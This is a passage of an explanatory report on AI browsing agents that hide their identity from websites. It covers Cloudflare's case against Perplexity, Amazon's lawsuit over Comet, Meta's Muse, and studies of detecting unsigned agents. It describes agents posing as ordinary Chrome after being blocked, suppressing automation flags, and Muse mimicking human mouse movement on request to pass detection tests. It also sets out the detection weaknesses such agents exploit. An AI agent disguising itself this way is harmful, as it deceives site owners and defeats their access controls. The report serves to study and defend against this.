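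The test partly supports Perplexity on the first point. Cloudflare prompted the visits by asking about the domains, so the test doesn't show that Perplexity would have collected those pages unless a user asked a question. In addition, the robots.txt standard was written for crawlers, and people can reasonably disagree about whether it applies to a program that fetches one page for one person.

But Perplexity already had a declared name for visits on behalf of users, and the websites had blocked that name. Acting for a user doesn't explain why the later requests looked like they came from Chrome. Search Engine World similarly criticizes Perplexity for reframing Cloudflare's main claim without disputing it.

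Perplexity disputed who had sent some of the traffic. Fast Company Middle East's *Inside the looming AI-agents war* reports that Perplexity's reply addressed its use of third-party crawlers. The dispute makes little difference to the result on the test domains. Hardly anyone outside Cloudflare could have known about those domains, so either Perplexity or a supplier working for it almost certainly fetched the pages.

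The estimate of 3 to 6 million requests a day may be too high if Perplexity used an outside supplier of crawlers or remote browsers. Such suppliers usually have many customers, and Cloudflare would have counted other customers' requests as Perplexity's if its fingerprint matched the supplier's software. Corral and colleagues give neither the fingerprint nor its error rate, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Cloudflare also sells bot protection, which gives it an interest in showing that the problem is large.

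The method would be hard to use against an unknown covert agent. Cloudflare already suspected Perplexity, and Perplexity answered questions about what it had read. If an agent had read the same pages without revealing their contents, the only evidence would have been its traffic. Cloudflare says its systems scored all the undeclared activity it observed as automated and that none of it passed their challenges, but Cloudflare couldn't observe requests that its fingerprint missed.

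### Amazon's lawsuit over Comet

Comet is a harder case because its agent, called the Assistant, works inside the user's own browser. The appeals court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026) describes how the agent works. When a user asks the Assistant to find a product, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Only the browser communicates with Amazon.

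Amazon therefore receives requests from the customer's home IP address. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) notes that these requests also carry Chrome's user-agent string, because Perplexity built Comet on Chromium, the open-source software Chrome is based on.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow the company's AI products in its store. Amazon repeated this after the launch and sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025. PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026) calls the suit Amazon's first legal action against an AI company over shopping agents.

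According to Srinivasan, Amazon's core complaint was that Comet identified itself as ordinary Chrome. Smith also considers this central to the dispute. Perplexity had decided not to send a user-agent string that would have shown when the Assistant was active and allowed Amazon to block it. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon first identified and blocked the Assistant.

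Perplexity maintained that its users were the ones visiting Amazon and that they had a right to choose their own AI. It also accused Amazon of protecting its advertising, saying in a statement reported in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* that agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertisements. PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* puts Amazon's advertising revenue for 2025 at about $68.6 billion.

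### The injunction and the appeal

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, and under a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, it had to show, among other things, that Perplexity intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without authorisation.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept the Assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts during the case. She found that the Assistant had the customer's permission but not Amazon's. Search Engine Journal explains that she treated these as separate requirements, so a shopper who gave Comet a password did not also give it the right to use that password on Amazon. The order never took practical effect because Chesney delayed it for a week and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, then put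 it on hold, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. Smith, writing for three judges, concluded that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed its computers. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, and the Assistant couldn't be the one accessing them because it is a tool, while the CFAA applies to people and companies. The court therefore reasoned that the user accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help.

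The judges were also reluctant to interpret a criminal law broadly. If Perplexity had broken it, customers who used Comet might have been guilty of helping. The court reached the same conclusion under the California law, which also depends on which person caused the access.

The decision is narrow. The court didn't decide whether an agent must identify itself, or whether Amazon's refusal would have mattered if Perplexity had accessed the store. It left open claims under other laws, and the possibility that different evidence would show Perplexity controlling the Assistant so closely that Perplexity itself was accessing Amazon. The court added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

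Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint. The complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Proving this might reopen the question of who accessed the store.

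The case was still going in December 2026, and no court has made a final ruling on whether Comet may shop at Amazon without identifying itself. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about actions by Perplexity's employees, might be viable. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that on 1 December, the judge dismissed part of the amended lawsuit but let Amazon pursue its claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads.

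The August decision may also affect how companies build agents. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), a law firm's analysis, advises operators to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the websites their agents use. An operator that follows this advice would move its agent from a data centre into the user's browser. The decision therefore gives companies a legal reason to choose the design whose requests are least likely to be signed.

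### What an agent can lose by declaring itself

A website can block a declared agent with a single rule. To block an undeclared one, it must first find it. The result depends on what the website wants:

| Website's policy | Declared agent | Undeclared agent |
|---|---|---|
| Welcomes agents | Gets in, with fewer challenges | May fail a challenge meant for bots |
| Refuses agents | Stays out | Gets in if it passes for a person |

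The benefits of signing, such as fewer wrongful blocks and better approval rates for payments, don't help an agent at a shop that has decided to refuse it.

Suppose people ask an agent to make 100 purchases, 20 of them on Amazon, and bot filters at every shop stop 15 percent of purchases by undeclared agents. If the agent doesn't declare itself, 15 purchases fail. If it declares itself everywhere, every filter lets it through but Amazon refuses it, so 20 fail. The operator therefore completes more purchases by leaving the agent undeclared, even though only Amazon objects to it.

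It does better still by declaring itself everywhere except Amazon. Amazon's filters stop 3 of the 20 purchases, and all the others succeed. Real operators also have to consider lawsuits, their reputation and the risk of losing approved status, which happened to Perplexity at Cloudflare. But if a few large shops refuse agents, operators are strongly tempted to declare their agents only at shops that accept them.

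Cloudflare described much the same pattern at Perplexity. Most of the requests it attributed to the company were declared, and the disguised ones appeared after a block. A survey that counted operators might therefore have listed Perplexity among those that declare themselves, even though millions of its requests a day did not. Measuring coverage would require counting requests, and coverage would probably be lowest at websites that refuse agents.

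If Cloudflare is right, Perplexity's disguised requests count as covert, but their apparent purpose was to answer a customer's question about a web page. Investigators looking for agents with more dangerous purposes would have to sort through many cases like this one.

### Whether website terms could require declaration

A website can require agents to identify themselves as a condition of use. Amazon's terms already do, as Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) notes, and the Ninth Circuit's footnote left Amazon free to rely on such terms.

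The customer has agreed to Amazon's terms, but the agent's operator may not have. Amazon could enforce the terms against customers, and according to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, it suspended some accounts before reversing course. A shop will rarely want to punish customers for buying through an agent, so it might instead sue the operator for tortious interference, which means wrongly causing someone else to break a contract. WSGR Data Advisor lists this among the claims that the Ninth Circuit didn't rule out.

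Terms also apply to one website at a time. If most large shops adopted the same rule, operators would have a good reason to make their agents declare themselves. But some of those shops would probably use the declarations to refuse agents, which would give operators more reason to hide them. A website that wants agents to declare themselves would do better to promise access in return, perhaps with limits on what they can do.

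### Whether computer-access law could require it

Srinivasan suggests a way to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US anti-hacking law. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court said that liability under the act depends on whether a gate is up or down, meaning whether the person was entitled to enter that part of the computer system. Robots.txt is a weak gate, but if a website required a valid signature for certain pages, an agent would have to present one, forge one or get around the check. A court could then tell from the records which of these the agent had done.

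This would work best for pages or interfaces that a website reserves for agents. An ordinary shop page has to stay open to people's browsers, so the gate would never apply to an agent that passed for a person.

The Ninth Circuit's decision, which came after Srinivasan wrote in January 2026, adds another obstacle. Even if the gate were clear, the court might find that the user, not the company that built the agent, went around it. The argument remains stronger against an agent in a data centre, where the operator's own computers contact the website. WSGR Data Advisor says the court left open claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits bypassing some technical protections.

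### What disclosure laws cover

Two well-known laws require some disclosure by bots or AI systems, but they were mainly meant to protect people who might be misled in a conversation.

California's bot-disclosure law, as passed in 2018, prohibits using a bot to interact with someone online with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. The operator must also intend to deceive them about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. The law's definition of a person includes companies, so a shop might try to rely on it, but an agent that places and pays for a genuine order hasn't deceived the shop about the order. The law also defines a bot as an account whose actions are almost all automated, which hardly describes a customer's Amazon account that an agent sometimes uses.

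Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This duty could apply if Nadia's agent opens a shop's chat window and asks a human assistant about delivery. If the agent only loads the product page and fills in the checkout form, it is interacting with the shop's server rather than a person. Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them, but that rule is not aimed at requests for web pages.

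A legislature could write a rule for requests to websites, but it would have to decide whether the rule applies to the company that makes the agent, the company that hosts it or the person who uses it. This matters most for open-source agents that people run on their own machines. Requiring those agents to sign their requests would also be unreasonable until they had a practical way to keep a key. A plain label in the User-Agent string would be much easier to require. Anyone could forge or omit it, but websites could at least separate out the agents that used it honestly.

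Covert operators would ignore a law requiring agents to declare themselves, much as they ignore website terms. The law could still be useful, because a missing signature is more suspicious when legitimate operators sign their agents. A large company unwilling to break the law might start declaring its agents even at shops that refuse them. Its competitors would face the same rule, so if violations could be detected, the company would no longer lose customers who want to use agents at those shops to competitors whose agents stay hidden.

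## Meta's Muse: an unsigned agent found by its behaviour, then signed

On 8 September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that people instruct by text message. For about a month, Muse's browser gave websites neither a name nor a signature, but several security companies still recognised it. Meta then began signing some of Muse's requests, so websites could compare their guesses about an undeclared agent with proof from Meta.

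### How Muse reaches a website

Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer) in Meta's cloud, with a built-in browser that the user can watch. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says the agent keeps working after the user closes the app and asks permission before buying anything. A second agent on the same machine, called the Sentinel, must approve everything Muse sends to the internet.

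Meta chose this design for security. SiliconANGLE reports that Tarek Sheasha, a vice president at Meta, described the virtual machine as a way to keep a user's trusted data away from the internet. This explains why Muse's requests come from a data centre, but not why they did not name the agent.

Search Engine Journal's *What Personal AI Agents Like Meta Muse And OpenAI Dots Mean* describes two ways for Muse to deal with a business. Some businesses have a *connector*, an interface through which Muse can search their products or use a customer's account. For any other business, Muse opens the business's ordinary web pages in what Meta calls "a real up-to-date Chromium-based browser". Meta had published no user-agent string, header or signature for that browser, so a business could know about Muse's visits through a connector but have no declared sign of its visits through the browser.

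Meta did tell its users that when Muse browses, "it will appear as your activity", so a clothing designer whose site Muse visits might later show the user an advertisement on Instagram. Meta gave no reason there for withholding the agent's name from the designer.

Fingerprint, a company that identifies browsers to prevent fraud, goes further in *How to Detect Meta’s Muse AI Agent Traffic*. It claims that Muse alters its browser's characteristics and suppresses the flags that normally show a program is controlling the browser. If so, Meta was open with the public about Muse but tried to stop individual websites from noticing it. Muse would count as covert even if Meta did this only to get customers past bot filters.

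Amazon objected to Muse before most people could use it. It asked Meta to remove its store from the agent, Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking Muse on the night of 20 September, according to The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026). Shoppers saw pop-ups saying that Muse violated Amazon's terms. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reported concerns about security, privacy and transparency, including that Muse didn't identify itself and that it seemed to capture and store customers' passwords. Meta says it stores the passwords securely and that Muse can use them without its AI model seeing them.

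The block also shows that, 12 days after the launch, Amazon could recognise at least some of Muse's visits without a name or signature.

### What the security companies measured

Most other evidence about Muse's traffic comes from companies that sell ways to detect it. They want customers to believe that agents are hard to detect and that their products can detect them. They also measure only their customers' websites, which aren't a random sample of the web.

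Cequence, one of these companies, found new automated traffic at a large telecom carrier. Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (2026) reports that the traffic appeared the day after "a major consumer platform" launched a personal agent in September. This description fits Muse, but the article doesn't name the agent. Within three weeks, the traffic grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The visitors logged in, passed the carrier's extra security checks, read bills and put devices in shopping carts while presenting themselves as an ordinary desktop browser.

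A browser update then exposed them. A browser normally includes its version number in the User-Agent string, so a website's operator can track how quickly a new version spreads. The carrier's human customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version. In the suspicious stream, its share rose from almost nothing to about 98 percent in 48 hours, as would happen if one company updated all the browsers on its own servers. Cequence scored more than 270,000 of these transactions as automated but not malicious, and the traffic continued under monitoring.

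The update was strong evidence that one operator ran the whole stream. But Cequence must have already used something else to separate the stream from the carrier's other visitors, or it couldn't have calculated that 98 percent.

Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* reports a larger count from DataDome. DataDome attributed 29.1 million requests across its network to Muse between 22 September, when the agent became fully available, and 3 October, or about 2.4 million a day. In a sample of this traffic, 99.3 percent of requests came from cloud providers or content delivery networks, whose servers pass web pages between websites and visitors. But the requests rose and fell over the day as people's activity does, unlike those of a crawler working to a schedule.

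The 99.3 percent figure is less informative if DataDome used addresses to decide which requests were Muse's. It would then probably have missed any Muse traffic from other addresses, and the sample would look more uniform than the agent's traffic as a whole.

Search Engine Journal reports that, across the whole of October, Muse made 59 percent of the agent requests on websites and apps that HUMAN Security protects, up from 40 percent in September. It made 3.7 times as many as ChatGPT Agent, which came second. HUMAN excludes crawlers from these figures. It identifies agents from their behaviour, their user-agent strings and, where available, information from the websites themselves. For Muse it also checked signatures, but HUMAN doesn't report how many requests it identified by each method. The 59 percent is a share of requests from only the agents that HUMAN recognised, so it doesn't measure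 how much agent traffic escapes detection.

The companies' figures can also seem to conflict because they count different things:

| Company | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cequence | Muse visits that included an action, such as signing in or buying, in its first 30 days | 51 percent |
| DataDome | Muse requests to sensitive pages, such as logins, forms and carts | 8.9 percent of a sample |
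| HUMAN | Requests by all agents to checkout and payment pages in October | 1.9 percent |

The Cequence figure comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *Bots Hide Behind AI Agent Names to Hunt for Secrets*. It measures the share of visits that include an action. If Muse makes 20 requests during a visit to a shop, 19 to look at products and one to sign in, that share is 100 percent, even though only 5 percent of the requests are actions.

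Cequence's study puts Muse's first appearance between 25 September and 7 October, which is hard to reconcile with the telecom traffic that began the day after the September launch. Cequence may have taken a few weeks to give Muse its own label, or the telecom traffic may have come from a different agent.

### Whether Muse looked like a person or a data centre

Meta told users that Muse would appear as their activity, while Jérôme Segura, DataDome's head of threat research, said that nearly all its requests looked like data-centre traffic. Both can be true. The browser resembled a customer's, and Muse could log in to the customer's account, but the requests came from a cloud address instead of the customer's home. The outcome depended on what a website checked:

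| Check | What it found before Muse began to sign |
|---|---|
| User-Agent string | An ordinary desktop browser |
| robots.txt | No name to which a rule could apply |
| Signature | None |
| Time of day | A pattern like that of human visitors |
| IP address | A cloud or delivery network, for nearly all requests in DataDome's sample |
| Spread of a browser update | A fleet under one operator, if the telecom traffic was Muse |
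| Pointer movement | Jumps from one click to the next |

The last check comes from Fullstory, which records how visitors use its customers' websites. In *Agentic Commerce is Live on Your Site. Can You See It?*, Fullstory says Muse's pointer "teleports" between clicks. Muse also never highlighted or copied text when it worked alone, and on one travel site it went to the flight results more often than the homepage. Meta's documentation suggests why the pointer jumps. The part of Muse that controls the browser reads the *accessibility tree*, the list of headings, buttons and links that a browser prepares for screen readers. It can pick a button from that list without moving a pointer across the page.

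The IP address was the simplest of these clues. A website that trusted only home connections and challenged every visitor from a data centre would have challenged Muse almost every time. Segura's warning that a policy of trusting home connections won't catch agents like Muse therefore seems too pessimistic.

But such a rule would produce many false positives. It would catch Muse and every other cloud-hosted agent, and also some users of VPNs and privacy proxies, whose shared addresses Cloudflare's *Forget IPs* describes. The website couldn't distinguish between these visitors by the rule alone, so a detection company needed the other clues too to identify the visitor.

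Fingerprint's product uses such a guess to label Muse a "bad" bot with an "unknown" identity and, in its sample result, "high" confidence. Fingerprint says "bad" means only that the agent doesn't declare itself, not that it is malicious. This is close to the argument from a missing signature. Fingerprint first recognises the visitor as an agent by other means, then counts the lack of a verifiable identity against it. But a shop that blocked everything labelled "bad" would turn away customers who had asked Muse to buy something.

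### How Meta began to sign

Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, reports that Segura noticed in DataDome's traffic that Meta had been adding Web Bot Auth signatures to some requests since about 12 October. The signed requests came from at least two sources, Muse and the crawler Meta-WebIndexer. When Segura described this on 30 October, he still saw relatively few signed requests and knew of no announcement from Meta. He interpreted this as a test. On 31 October, Meta's public page about its crawlers didn't mention signatures.

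The number of signed requests then rose quickly. By 10 November, about half of Muse's requests on DataDome's network carried a signature, according to Search Engine Journal. So even the most active agent in HUMAN's data was still sending about half of its requests on that network unsigned a month after Meta started signing them.

Meta also moved Muse's keys from a directory at meta.com to one at muse.ai between 7 and 9 November. Because Web Bot Auth now ties identity to the directory's address, the move effectively gave Muse a new identity. A website that accepted only meta.com would no longer have recognised genuine Muse requests. Once websites update their lists, the separate address should make it easier to admit Muse without admitting Meta's crawlers.

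It isn't clear which half of the requests Meta signed. Arkose Labs, another security company, predicted in *Our response to the OpenAI-led open letter on cyber defense* that Muse would identify itself selectively. Being recognised could help a payment succeed at a checkout but get the agent blocked at a login page. DataDome's total is equally consistent with this and with a gradual rollout in which Meta switched on signing for some of its servers first. A count of signed requests by type of page would help distinguish the two.

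Around 16 October of the same month, Fullstory's detector suddenly found much less Muse traffic, although Fullstory believed that people were using the agent as before. In *Agent Observability in the Age of Undercover AI Shoppers. Game On*, Fullstory accuses Muse of changing its behaviour to avoid detection. Fullstory went back to sessions it had already recorded, built a new detector within hours and stopped publishing its methods.

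The drop shows that Muse's behaviour changed, but not why. An ordinary software update could have changed how the pointer moved. Meta had also begun signing some of Muse's requests only four days earlier, which would be odd if it were trying to make the agent harder to recognise. It might still have wanted some websites to recognise Muse and others not to.

### What the signature added

For a website that had already recognised Muse, a valid signature replaced a guess with proof that the request came from Meta. Proof matters because other bots falsely use agents' names. In one week of October, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular consumer agent, which Help Net Security doesn't identify. The visits came from attackers trying stolen passwords on the login page, and every attempt failed. There were about one and a half times as many of these visits as genuine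 agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries that week.

If the real agent had signed every request, the marketplace could have rejected the impostors for lacking a signature. But if an agent signs only half of its requests, as Google-Agent did, rejecting unsigned requests would also turn away genuine visits. Segura therefore advised websites to keep using fingerprinting to find Meta's unsigned traffic.

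Signed requests can also help a detection company test its own methods. If a company hides the signatures on 1,000 Muse requests from its behavioural detector, and the detector labels 900 of them as Muse, then it misses about 10 percent of signed requests. That rate may not hold for unsigned requests, since Meta may sign at some kinds of website before others. The test also doesn't measure how often the detector mistakes a person for Muse. HUMAN, DataDome and Cequence have reported how much Muse traffic they found, but neither error rate can be calculated from those totals.

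### Why one small agent would be harder to find

Muse was unusually easy to study. Its launch date was public, so a company could look for traffic that began that week. Anyone with access could also send Muse to their own website and record what it did. A detection company can't send a covert agent to its own website if it doesn't know the agent exists.

The size of the fleet also made it easier to detect. If a quarter of people install a browser update within two days of its release, the chance that 20 unrelated visitors to a website have all installed it by then is about one in a trillion (0.25²⁰). If 20 suspicious visitors have all done so, they almost certainly share an operator. A single agent that updates that quickly doesn't stand out, because one person in four does the same.

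A small agent might also lack Muse's other giveaways. It can run from a home connection rather than a data-centre address, and its user may be able to disguise its behaviour just by asking it to act like a person. When one of Fullstory's engineers told Muse to browse his own website "like a human" and try to avoid detection, Muse added pauses and curved mouse movements, and it passed several simple tests meant to tell people from agents.

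Even Fullstory's quick recovery depended on Muse's popularity. The company realised its detector had failed when traffic from this widely used agent appeared to fall sharply for no good reason. If a detector loses track of a single covert agent, the count falls from one to zero, just as it would if the agent had stopped visiting.

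## How well websites recognise agents that do not sign

The companies that tracked Muse couldn't fully measure their mistakes because they didn't know for certain which visitors were agents. Researchers have avoided this problem by building test websites, sending agents and people to them, and checking whether a program can tell the two apart. The programs classify nearly every visit correctly, but almost all of these results are for agents they were already trained to recognise.

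### FP-Agent's test of seven agents

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) tested seven agents that work through a browser. OpenAI's Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome run on the user's own computer, while ChatGPT Agent and Meta's Manus run in the cloud. Browser Use and Skyvern are open-source tools that the researchers ran on their own machines. The researchers cite Atlas, Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern as examples of agents that don't take part in Web Bot Auth.

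The test website had three tasks: booking a flight, shopping, and replying in a forum. Each visitor got a separate address on the site, so the researchers always knew who was visiting. They ran each agent 1,000 times. For comparison, 56 students did the same tasks on their own computers, in 546 sessions altogether.

A script on the pages recorded 418 features of the visitor's browser and machine, such as screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. It also recorded 50 features of how the visitor typed, scrolled and moved the mouse.

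The agents behaved very differently from the students. Their pointers jumped straight to each click, as Muse's did, while the students' pointers moved continuously. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted text into forms, and Claude usually filled in fields without typing. Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern typed, but with average gaps of only 1 to 10 milliseconds between keys. ChatGPT Agent sometimes identified its system as a Mac but pasted with Ctrl+V instead of the Mac shortcut, Cmd+V.

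Wang and colleagues then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, on 80 percent of the sessions. It labelled each of the other 20 percent as one of the seven agents or as a person. The table gives its F1 scores, which combine how often a label is right with how many of the sessions that should get that label do get it. A perfect score is 1.

| Evidence used | Tasks seen in training | Task left out of training |
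|---|---|---|
| Browser and machine | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Both | 1.000 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

With only the browser evidence, the classifier often confused Atlas, Browser Use and Claude with one another, because they had run in similar browsers on the same computers. Using behaviour, it told them apart almost perfectly on tasks it had trained on, but less well on new tasks. Some of the errors on new tasks may not matter for finding undeclared agents, because the score also falls when the classifier mistakes one agent for another, such as Comet for Atlas.

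The high scores from combining both kinds of evidence are probably too optimistic for an agent in a customer's own browser. The students used their own computers and the agents used the researchers', so the classifier could have partly learned to tell the computers apart. Wang and colleagues caution that people and agents might share browser features in practice. If Nadia's agent runs in her browser, it has the same screen, fonts and processor as she does, so the classifier has to rely more on behaviour.

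The classifier also needs time to observe that behaviour. With both kinds of evidence, its score kept improving for about a minute, which is longer than many visits to a web page.

FP-Agent didn't include any ordinary bots. If a fixed script that checks prices had visited the site, the classifier would have had no correct label for it and might well have classified it as an agent.

### An agent that nobody has trained on

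A covert agent may be one that no detection company has studied. Wang and colleagues did not design FP-Agent to identify new agents, and every agent in their test also appeared in the training data. The classifier would have to label a new agent as one of the seven it knows or as a person. The new agent would go undetected only if it were labelled a person, since the wrong agent label would still identify it as an agent.

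Wang and colleagues think some differences between agents and people may carry over to new agents. This is plausible because a pointer that jumps looks automated whatever software controls it. A direct test would train the classifier on six agents and count how many of the seventh agent's sessions it labelled as human. They ran the equivalent test with tasks, holding out tasks instead of agents.

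Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, did leave agents out of training, but to test whether a classifier could tell that an AI model was unfamiliar. They ran 14 models through the same browser-control software on Wikipedia and Amazon, then trained the classifier on 13 at a time and tested it on the fourteenth. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, most models scored above 0.6, but the best result was only 0.84 and the worst was 0.38.

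These scores rest on the assumption that the website already knows the visitor is an agent, so they don't show whether a new agent would pass for a person. Low scores might even mean that new agents are easier to detect, because a classifier that separates agents from people may well catch a new agent that is hard to distinguish from familiar ones.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also found that a classifier trained on agents using one browser-control program did little better than chance at identifying the models behind agents using another. An agent's behaviour therefore depends heavily on the software around the model, and an operator with unusual software might produce behaviour that no classifier has been trained on.

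Even a familiar agent can change its behaviour. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) report 100 percent accuracy in distinguishing six agents, people and traditional crawlers on their own test website. In their data, ChatGPT's agent entered text one character at a time, whereas in FP-Agent it pasted text. The two teams may have used different versions or settings. A detection company would have to keep collecting new examples to account for such changes.

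### Separating agents from ordinary bots

Someone looking for unsigned agents has to separate them from ordinary scripts as well as from people. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents with people and with three common tools for controlling a browser from a script. Its classifier, which did not use behaviour, was 60 percent accurate with network addresses alone, 45 percent with only the opening message of the encrypted connection, and 93 percent with only browser features. With all three, it was 99.3 percent accurate.

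The researchers themselves were the human users in this test, on the same two Linux computers that ran the local agents. This makes the comparison fairer than FP-Agent's in one way, because the classifier couldn't tell people from local agents just by the computer they used. But two Linux computers are a poor sample of the phones and laptops that a shop's customers use.

Agents on those computers were harder to identify than cloud agents because they shared the user's network address and often the browser's connection settings. Some cloud agents were also less obvious than Muse. The ordinary cloud versions of Browser Use and Skyvern almost always arrived from addresses that looked like home connections, so a rule against data-centre addresses would have missed nearly all their visits. Settings meant to make an agent stealthier often made it easier to detect, because they introduced inconsistencies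 that a normal browser wouldn't have.

*Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) compared twelve people, three kinds of agent and six kinds of bot on a copy of a shopping website. Some of the bots posed as people or as agents. Xu and Li trained four classifiers on behaviour, timing and browser features, then tested them on a task and people that were not in the training data, but with the same kinds of agent and bot.

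The best classifier labelled all 600 test visits correctly. Two others mislabelled 46 and 47 of the 360 bot visits as agents, about 13 percent each. Such errors would lead investigators to pursue ordinary scripts. None of the four classifiers mistook a person for an agent, but the test had only 24 human visits, made by four people.

### Asking for proof that a model is taking part

Xu and Li's main proposal is a way for an agent to prove that a language model is taking part in an interaction. They point out that a signature can't prove this, because a script can use the same signing key. They want an equivalent of the CAPTCHA that is easy for a language model but hard for a simple script.

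Their test works like this:

1. The website picks some random facts, such as laboratory measurements for six substances.
2. It inserts them into a prewritten report of several hundred words, along with distracting figures, and adds a question.
3. It calculates the answer directly from the facts it picked, so it doesn't need a language model of its own.
4. It sends the visitor the report and the question, and compares the visitor's answer with its own.

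One question is which of two receptors, GABA-A or CXCR4, had the higher IC50, a measure of how much of a substance is needed for a given effect. The answer is CXCR4, at 8.35 compared with 0.14 for GABA-A. Both values appear in a paragraph of the report that is full of other numbers.

Eight language models together answered 772 of 800 questions correctly, or 96.5 percent, and the weakest model got 85 percent. Two simple scripts that Xu and Li wrote for comparison got 21 and 4 percent. A more sophisticated script might do better, especially if its author had collected many of the reports and worked out the templates. Typical response times ranged from 1.4 to 6.1 seconds across models, and an answer used about 1,650 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) on average.

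Passing the test shows only that a model helped with that answer. Xu and Li acknowledge that a client could use a model for the test and a script for everything afterwards. They would limit this by making each pass expire and restricting what it allows. Their proposed score for how likely a visitor is to be an agent is less strict about signatures than their argument suggests. It gives the maximum of 100 to any visitor that passes the test or presents a verified declaration, although a script could present such a declaration.

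The test does not expose an agent that avoids it. A CAPTCHA can stop bots because they have to pass it to continue and many can't, but a covert agent can stay hidden by failing this test, which it can easily do by giving a wrong answer or closing the page. A human shopper would probably also close the page rather than read 800 words of biochemistry. The test is therefore useful for a service that admits only agents, since it can keep out any visitor that declines, but on pages that are also open to people, declining does not show whether the visitor is a person or an agent.

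### What websites stop in practice

Most websites use much weaker detection than these laboratories do. According to DataDome's *State of Bot & Agent Security Report, 2026* (2026), 65.3 percent of the popular websites it tested stopped none of ten simulated bots, and only 2.4 percent stopped all ten. Only 3.1 percent stopped all the bots that used a real browser, which are the most similar to agents.

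In a test described in Help Net Security's *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test*, DataDome sent bots to the homepages of 21,491 websites from home internet addresses in the United States, Canada and France. The bots included simple scripts, bots using the names of well-known AI services, tools with forged browser details, and automated copies of real browsers. A website passed if it stopped or challenged the bot.

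DataDome sells bot protection, and its test probably makes websites look worse at detection than they are. Many websites let anyone see their homepage but check visitors more carefully at login or payment, which DataDome didn't test. A website might also recognise a bot and let it in. In a separate test, DataDome (2026) sent about 700,000 websites a request with a ChatGPT-style name, and 79.7 percent neither blocked nor challenged it. Some of the owners of those websites may want visits from ChatGPT.

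The results also don't show how many websites would recognise a real agent, since DataDome doesn't describe any of the ten bots as using an AI model to choose its actions. Two of the academic studies tested real agents against commercial defences. Wang and colleagues turned on the AI-bot controls in Cloudflare's free plan, and these fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus. Manus was on Cloudflare's list of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it by its declared identity. Fayolle and colleagues found that OpenClaw and one configuration of Claude for Chrome got past every defence they tried, including CAPTCHAs, although their own classifier could identify both agents.

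These tests may already understate what Cloudflare can detect, because neither study included a tool that it began offering all its customers on 13 July 2026. Cloudflare's *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026) describes the tool, which observes behaviour throughout a visit.

### The error rates that a flagging scheme would need

To decide whether flags on unsigned agents would be useful, a website would need at least three error rates:

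| Error rate | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| People labelled as agents | Customers face needless checks |
| Ordinary bots labelled as agents | Investigators waste time on scripts |
| Unsigned agents labelled as people or ordinary bots | Covert agents escape |

The last rate should be reported separately for agents that run in the cloud, agents that run in users' own browsers, and agents absent from the training data. A single average could look good even if the classifier catches nearly all the familiar cloud agents but misses most of the others.

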